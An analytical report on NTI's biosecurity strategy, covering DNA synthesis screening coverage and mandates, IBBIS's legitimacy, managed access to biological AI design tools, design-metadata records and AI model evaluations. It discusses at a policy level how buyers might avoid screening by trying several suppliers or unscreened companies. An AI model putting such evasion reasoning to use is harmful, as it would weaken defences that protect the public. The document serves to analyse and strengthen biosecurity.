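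The usual argument for a law requiring screening starts from the estimate Yassif gave Wiblin in 2021, that companies with about 80% of the market screened their orders. A buyer who picked a supplier at random, in proportion to sales, would have the order screened about four times in five, but a buyer who knows of one company that doesn't screen may be able to avoid screening entirely.

Most buyers with bad intentions would probably be somewhere in between, unsure which companies screen. Suppose such a buyer tries *n* suppliers, each with an 80% chance of screening, and that screening always works. The chance of getting an order through at least once is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% after one attempt, 49% after three and 67% after five. These figures assume that the buyer can keep trying after a refusal. If the first refusal brings in the police and prevents a second attempt, the chance stays at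 20%. Reporting and record-keeping may therefore matter as much as refusing the order.

IFP uses this reasoning to reject the view that one careless supplier undoes everyone else's work. Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. But the comparison is loose, because a car thief takes the same risk repeatedly, while someone who wants a pathogen may need to succeed only once. In IFP's own model of DNA orders, patchy coverage brought almost no benefit, and gains were rapid only after 50–60% of suppliers screened. IFP concluded that voluntary adoption would not reach that level.

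The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the trade group whose members promise to screen, and it describes their share of world production capacity. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering-biology consortium EBRC, says nobody knows what share of commercial DNA companies screen.

Screening looks less common when measured by the share of companies rather than the share of capacity. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, used an IBBIS map of more than 700 suppliers and found that only a small fraction had screening that outsiders could identify. Others may screen without advertising it. Still, if 20 out of 200 companies held 80% of the capacity and only those 20 screened, a buyer who picked a company at random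 would face screening one time in ten. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of *companies* to screen by 2030, which is much harder than reaching 80% of capacity.

NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from a commission that advises the US Congress on biotechnology, warned that an American screening mandate could drive customers and suppliers to countries without one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want to sell to Americans may adopt American rules. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool for this reason.

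Voluntary tools and binding rules depend on each other more than the dispute suggests. Free software makes a mandate cheaper to comply with, and a mandate gives companies a reason to install the software. IBBIS is counting on that incentive. In its funding request, it estimated a roughly 15% chance that new rules in California, the United States and the European Union would all be too weak to motivate companies, and it listed this among the most likely ways its outreach could fail.

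### NTI's move towards binding law

NTI has always wanted more than voluntary measures. In 2019, its working group hoped that governments would make screening a condition of doing business in their countries. But BIRRI's early work focused on tools and norms, and NTI's calls for legislation became much more direct later.

On 18 October 2023 Yassif testified to the House subcommittee investigating the COVID-19 pandemic. NTI reported that she proposed steps for Congress to take and argued for an international approach to biosafety and biosecurity. When a member asked whether the country was ready for the next pandemic, she said it was not.

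In April 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its screening standards. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, called for a replacement policy within 90 days. It also sought to cover research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NTI saw promise in the order but objected to its pause on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. NTI thought the pause could weaken the country's defences against biological threats.

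In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. NTI endorsed the bill, according to Longterm Wiki. In June, NTI's chief executive, Christine Wormuth, joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked for mandatory screening. Wormuth wrote that "voluntary measures can leave dangerous gaps."

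The replacement policy finally appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

- Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
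- They must check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or longer.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The certificate is close to the seal of approval NTI once had in mind, but a government awards it and federally funded buyers can't ignore it. NIST will also test suppliers and screening software, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

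NTI welcomed the policy but pointed out that it does not cover privately funded laboratories and individuals, and that a later administration could change it. NTI asked Congress to combine the Senate bill with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier. As of December 2026 the Cotton–Klobuchar bill had not become law, and its last known stage was committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a new law early in the next one. A narrower bill on technical standards, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, went from the House to the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50.

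### What controls cost research

If the sceptical researchers Yassif described in 2021 are right about the danger, controls can easily do more harm than good, because they are certain to slow research with delays and paperwork, while the disaster they are supposed to prevent may never have been likely. Under the new American policy, violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Universities may therefore be more cautious than the rules require.

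*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but expected them to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate pandemics.

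Jordan replies for NTI that biotechnology needs "guardrails, not brakes". He argues that good safeguards let research move quickly despite the dangers, and he concedes that badly designed ones slow or stop it. The principle is sensible, but it gives no way to estimate how much research a particular rule will hold back. NTI's objection to the gain-of-function pause is more informative, because it shows that NTI will oppose a control when it thinks too much research would be lost. The pause stops experiments altogether, whereas screening delays some orders and blocks a few.

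IFP cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent. Much of that return must depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which nobody knows. If the benefit is proportional to that risk, screening would cost more than it saves once the true risk is below about 29% of the assumed one, and a sceptic could reasonably believe it is that low. Costs may well fall, though. IFP reports a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI, with no loss of accuracy.

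### Who gave IBBIS the authority?

IBBIS has no legal power over any company. In 2021, Yassif planned for it to gain legitimacy by working closely with the World Health Organization and the UN bodies around the Biological Weapons Convention. The British government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy named IBBIS among the non-governmental bodies the government would work closely with. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a presentation for IBBIS (Peresson, 2025), lists the WHO, the convention's support unit and the International Organization for Standardization among IBBIS's partners, but neither these partnerships nor the British strategy amount to a mandate from governments.

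The money also comes from a small group of funders. Sentinel Bio was IBBIS's main funder in the year before its 2026 funding request, though IBBIS says the grants went mostly to policy and standards work and very little went to the software. Sentinel Bio also signed the Bio Funders Compact and paid for the modelling behind the 80% goal. In November 2026 it hired Tessa Alexanian, who had spent several years building the Common Mechanism (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A DNA company in China or India could fairly ask why IBBIS, a Swiss foundation with American funding, should decide what counts as a dangerous order.

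IBBIS can reply that anyone may inspect its software and any company may decline it. It also isn't displacing a public authority, since no binding global standard exists. Zakaria and colleagues, who include an IBBIS author, found that many suppliers in poorer countries lack screening rules because their governments haven't yet taken up the subject, and rarely because of opposition. They suggest letting these suppliers adopt screening in stages.

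This defence works as long as adoption is voluntary. Under the new American policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, and foreign companies that want to supply federally funded laboratories will have to follow it. Unlike IBBIS, NIST has a public mandate, but that mandate comes only from Americans.

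## How the strategy was extended to AI and biology

None of the five proposals from BIRRI's launch in 2018 concerned AI. At the 2025 meeting in Amsterdam, AI was one of three subjects, alongside DNA synthesis screening and mirror life. NTI uses the term AIxBio for the use of AI in the life sciences and its risks.

Mirror life means organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Nobody has created any, but immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. The subject has little to do with AI, and NTI has approached it through the same people as its earlier work on dangerous research. NTI reported that participants in Amsterdam wanted red lines for mirror-biology research and wanted funders, suppliers and journals to help enforce them. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible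 AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), says that nobody should ever create such organisms. CACDA signed it after unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The two organisations also called for technical safeguards on AIxBio and mandatory DNA screening.

### From a report to a forum

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) is the NTI report on which most of the later AI work was based. Yassif was one of its five authors, who interviewed more than 30 specialists. The report urged AI developers to adopt existing safeguards and to study less certain ones, such as restricting access to biological design tools. It also recommended an international forum where developers and biosecurity specialists could work out common practices.

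That forum first met online on 10 and 11 April 2024. NTI brought together more than 25 people, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. Participants wanted countries without advanced AI to be involved too. One said that the benefits would require investment but the risks would arrive without it.

In June, participants at the annual BIRRI meeting in Cambridge, England, discussed a research agenda for AI safeguards and ideas for pilot projects. That autumn, NTI set up two working groups, one on safeguards for design tools and the other on tracking new capabilities and testing models. The forum is now called the AIxBio Global Forum.

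In February 2025 NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for senior leaders, based on a scenario in which extremists use AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. O'Prey and Teran conclude in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that the scenario is plausible in the near term and that existing security arrangements could not cope with it. The claim of plausibility depends on the technical and counter-terrorism experts who found the scenario credible. The exercise is not evidence of plausibility, since its designers chose what the AI could do.

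In July, more than 35 experts signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and an Anthropic employee, as well as Yassif and several others who had worked for NTI.

Two more projects appeared in 2026, the year Jordan took over. One is a survey of new AIxBio capabilities, which NTI publishes every six months after consulting 10 to 20 experts. The first edition came out in March and was based on interviews held before Jordan returned. That summer, NTI and the Chinese AI-safety organisation Concordia AI launched the other project, a working group on how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities.

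### Chatbots and design tools

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished between two technologies that people often discuss together, large language models and biological design tools, and NTI has kept the distinction. Large language models, which power chatbots, are trained mainly on text. Biological design tools are trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences, and specialists use them to design new molecules.

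NTI is concerned that chatbots could help people who know little biology. Carter and colleagues thought in 2023 that a chatbot could introduce a novice to dangerous pathogens and explain how to find equipment or outside help. But it would mostly repeat public information, sometimes wrongly, and the novice would still need money, materials and practical skill learned in a laboratory.

Carter and colleagues feared that design tools could help people who are already capable produce toxins or pathogens more harmful than anything in nature, though they were unsure whether the tools would ever reliably design something as complex as a pathogen. The 2025 statement warns that AI could lower the barriers to causing biological harm and raise the ceiling on how severe that harm could be. It adds that AI could also weaken defences such as outbreak detection and DNA screening. The signatories thought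 that, without enough safeguards, an AI-designed pathogen worse than natural ones could be feasible "within the next few years".

The two technologies are starting to merge, because AI agents can now operate design tools. They still need different safeguards. A chatbot company usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse requests and ban users. Academic laboratories release many design tools for anyone to download, and after that nobody can block a request or a user. Most of NTI's technical proposals are about design tools.

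### Managed access

NTI called for written rules on access to these tools in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024). Carter and Butchello supplied them in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Managed access means that how much access a user gets depends on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy.

The developer first assigns the tool one of four risk levels, ideally with help from biosecurity specialists. The level depends mainly on how far someone could misuse the tool. It also rises if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike those in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1. A broad model of protein or DNA sequences is at level 2 if nobody has tested the model in a laboratory. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous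 pathogens and checked against new experiments.

The developer then chooses what to share. Users who receive the full model, including its code, training data and weights (the numbers set during training), can alter it or remove its safeguards. Users who connect through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers, can only send requests, which the host can monitor.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
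|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

For every tool above level 1, API access requires the same check as access to a full model one level lower. A developer can confirm a user's affiliation by checking an institutional email address. To establish the user's reason for wanting access, the developer might hold a video call and look for publications. To verify a specific project, the developer would also check the funding documents or contact a colleague. Carter and Butchello offer these checks as guidance, and no regulator enforces them.

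The developer, or a platform that hosts the tool, therefore makes every decision. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a laboratory that wants its tool widely used has a reason to choose a low level, and many laboratories lack the expertise to choose correctly. Carter and Butchello acknowledge the lack of expertise. They also found that small organisations worried about legal fees and staff time, and that legitimacy checks tend to favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They want funders to pay for shared platforms and the criteria to be flexible.

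A model's level can also change after release. If someone shows in the laboratory that a level 2 model can design working viruses, it belongs at a higher level, but the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded. Stricter control can fail too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and reports of unauthorised access followed within days.

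Checking users has some support outside NTI. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filtering a model's outputs is poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They propose three tiers of customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. The approach is already in use, as Microsoft and IBBIS have set up tiered access to sensitive data and tools from a study of DNA screening.

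### A record that travels with the sequence

Because DNA screening mostly looks for known threats, it works less well for a design that resembles nothing in nature. According to NTI, the patch described in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) raised detection of AI-redesigned harmful proteins to 72% on average and to 97% for the variants most likely to work. Far more proteins could be designed than exist in nature. Lattice Automation and NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025) puts the number of distinct natural proteins at around 10¹². A protein 200 amino acids long has 20²⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁶⁰.

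Lattice Automation, a software company, and NTI propose to send each DNA sequence to the supplier with a record of how it was designed. Suppose a scientist designs a sequence in one program, adjusts it in another, relabels parts of it and orders it from a supplier. The software would log each step in order, including the programs and settings used, who made each change and when, and the results of any earlier screening. It would also record the intended use. Jordan says the prototype signs this record with a cryptographic key. The supplier would screen the sequence as before, but if the result was unclear, it could consult the record without having to write to the customer.

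A signature can show who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the stated purpose is true. The proposal also assumes that the design software is not compromised. A malicious customer could send no record, and for now a supplier would have little reason to find that suspicious, since few honest customers have one either. The record would be much more informative if most design programs produced it automatically, so NTI again depends on wide adoption.

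### The case for open models

When biologists publish their tools in full, others can check the results, repeat the work and improve on it. Many journals and funders also require full publication. Open tools may also spread the benefits of AI more widely. In NTI's spring survey, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) found that private datasets increasingly drive progress, which could concentrate the best tools in a few rich companies. Outsiders also know less about what those companies' models can do.

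Carter and Butchello reply that releasing a tool openly does not necessarily make it accessible. A scientist without powerful computers or programming skills may get more from a well-run API than from a free download. They also count peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for full access. This answers part of the objection, but an outsider with an unusual idea and no affiliation would still have to persuade someone to give them access.

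Restrictions may also not last. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, reports that an open competitor to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, appeared within six months. Its developers achieved comparable results with a quarter of the computing power. If that is typical, restricting a tool delays competitors by months, which is useful only if defences improve in the meantime. Copying is harder when a tool depends on data that only its developer holds. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses NTI's framework alongside a separate proposal to govern biological data.

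### How much AI adds to the danger

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a debate over how far AI enables a wider range of people to do biological experiments. Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports each side.

Leading chatbots now outperform human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions in the experts' own specialities. This weakens the sceptics' case on written knowledge, but answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. Teran considers uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't, much more informative than written tests. She calls their early results for novices doing laboratory work mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their newest models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, though not as much as an expert could in developing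 a new catastrophic weapon.

The developers of Evo, an AI model that writes DNA, used it to generate 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) treats AI-produced viruses as a reason to build layered defences before the ability becomes undeniable. However, the team had to tune the model to that one virus and filter its output. Broad biological models also still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, and specialised tools generally do better.

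Automated laboratories have a similar limitation. GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in one project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, but the experts Teran consulted said such laboratories could automate particular workflows, not the range of tasks a human researcher handles.

The doubts are therefore strongest about AI's effect on physical work, and weaker than they were in 2023 about its effect on knowledge and design. They may also become outdated quickly. OpenAI was releasing a new model about every six weeks in spring 2026, so by the time a careful uplift study is published, users can easily have replaced the model it tested.

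NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) explains why test results alone cannot establish how much biological risk a model poses. None of the tests measures that risk directly. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not draw it out. Changing one setting, such as how long the model reasons, can change the score. Even a reliable high score indicates more danger only if the ability removes a real obstacle for a particular kind of attacker.

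Edward You, who worked on the 2010 US guidance for DNA suppliers as an FBI agent, wants the debate to give at least as much attention to AI's use in defence. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he adds that the guidance addressed what people order much better than why they order it.

### Triggers agreed in advance

On 6 October 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covered biosecurity among other risks. Three days later Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, objected that it left the companies to decide when a risk had become serious enough to act. Panjabi wanted a specific, observable trigger for each action, chosen before a crisis, and proposed three:

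- If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory, design tools should carry watermarks and tracing.
- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, screening should expand at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

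Panjabi accepts that AI has not removed the physical barriers, so a sceptic could support the plan without agreeing that the danger is already high. However, some of these actions have to be taken before the events that are meant to trigger them. Without tracing, a supplier may never learn that AI designed a sequence, and novices may become more capable without anyone noticing if there are no independent tests. Panjabi's list is therefore more convincing as a case for building these systems now than as a list of events to wait for before acting.

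NTI has not proposed triggers of this kind. Experts told Teran that the field has focused on tests without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the results don't lead to policy. The evaluation group plans an exercise in which participants decide how to respond to the same finding, which could show how much their thresholds differ. It will not make release decisions for them.

### Can the BIRRI method keep up?

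With DNA screening, NTI gathered the people involved, tested a shared tool and then helped to create an institution to run it. NTI has taken much the same approach with AI, except that the forum remains an NTI project.

There are only a few leading chatbot companies, so they should be easier to gather than hundreds of DNA suppliers, and two of them attended the forum's first meeting. But they have their own biosecurity staff and need NTI's tools less than a small DNA company needs free screening software. They also move much faster than NTI, which took 27 months to get from the 2023 report to the managed access framework. At its spring 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 19 models in that time.

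The evaluation group offers these companies a common way to compare results across China, Europe, Britain and the United States, which they can't easily produce alone. NTI has limited the group's powers so that rivals will join. Members may discuss only public information, and the group will not certify a model or audit a company. These limits probably make it easier for Chinese and American specialists to take part, but they also prevent the group from checking what a company keeps private.

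BIRRI's method seems better suited to design tools because many of their developers are academics who depend on grants and journals, like the scientists BIRRI first worked with. A funder can require a risk assessment before anyone trains a model and pay for the API that makes managed access affordable. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* recommends that funders consider biosecurity in their decisions and work with the Bio Funders Compact.

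Funders have also become more interested in AI. Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals until 11 May 2026 and expected to direct more than $100 million in grants that year. Its reasons included the danger from mirror bacteria and the possibility that AI would help people develop new biological weapons. The call came two and a half years after NTI's first major report on AI, and there is no evidence that either organisation's interest led to the other's. Fidelity Charitable, which passes on money from individual donors, supported the NTI report, and Sentinel Bio paid for the managed access framework.
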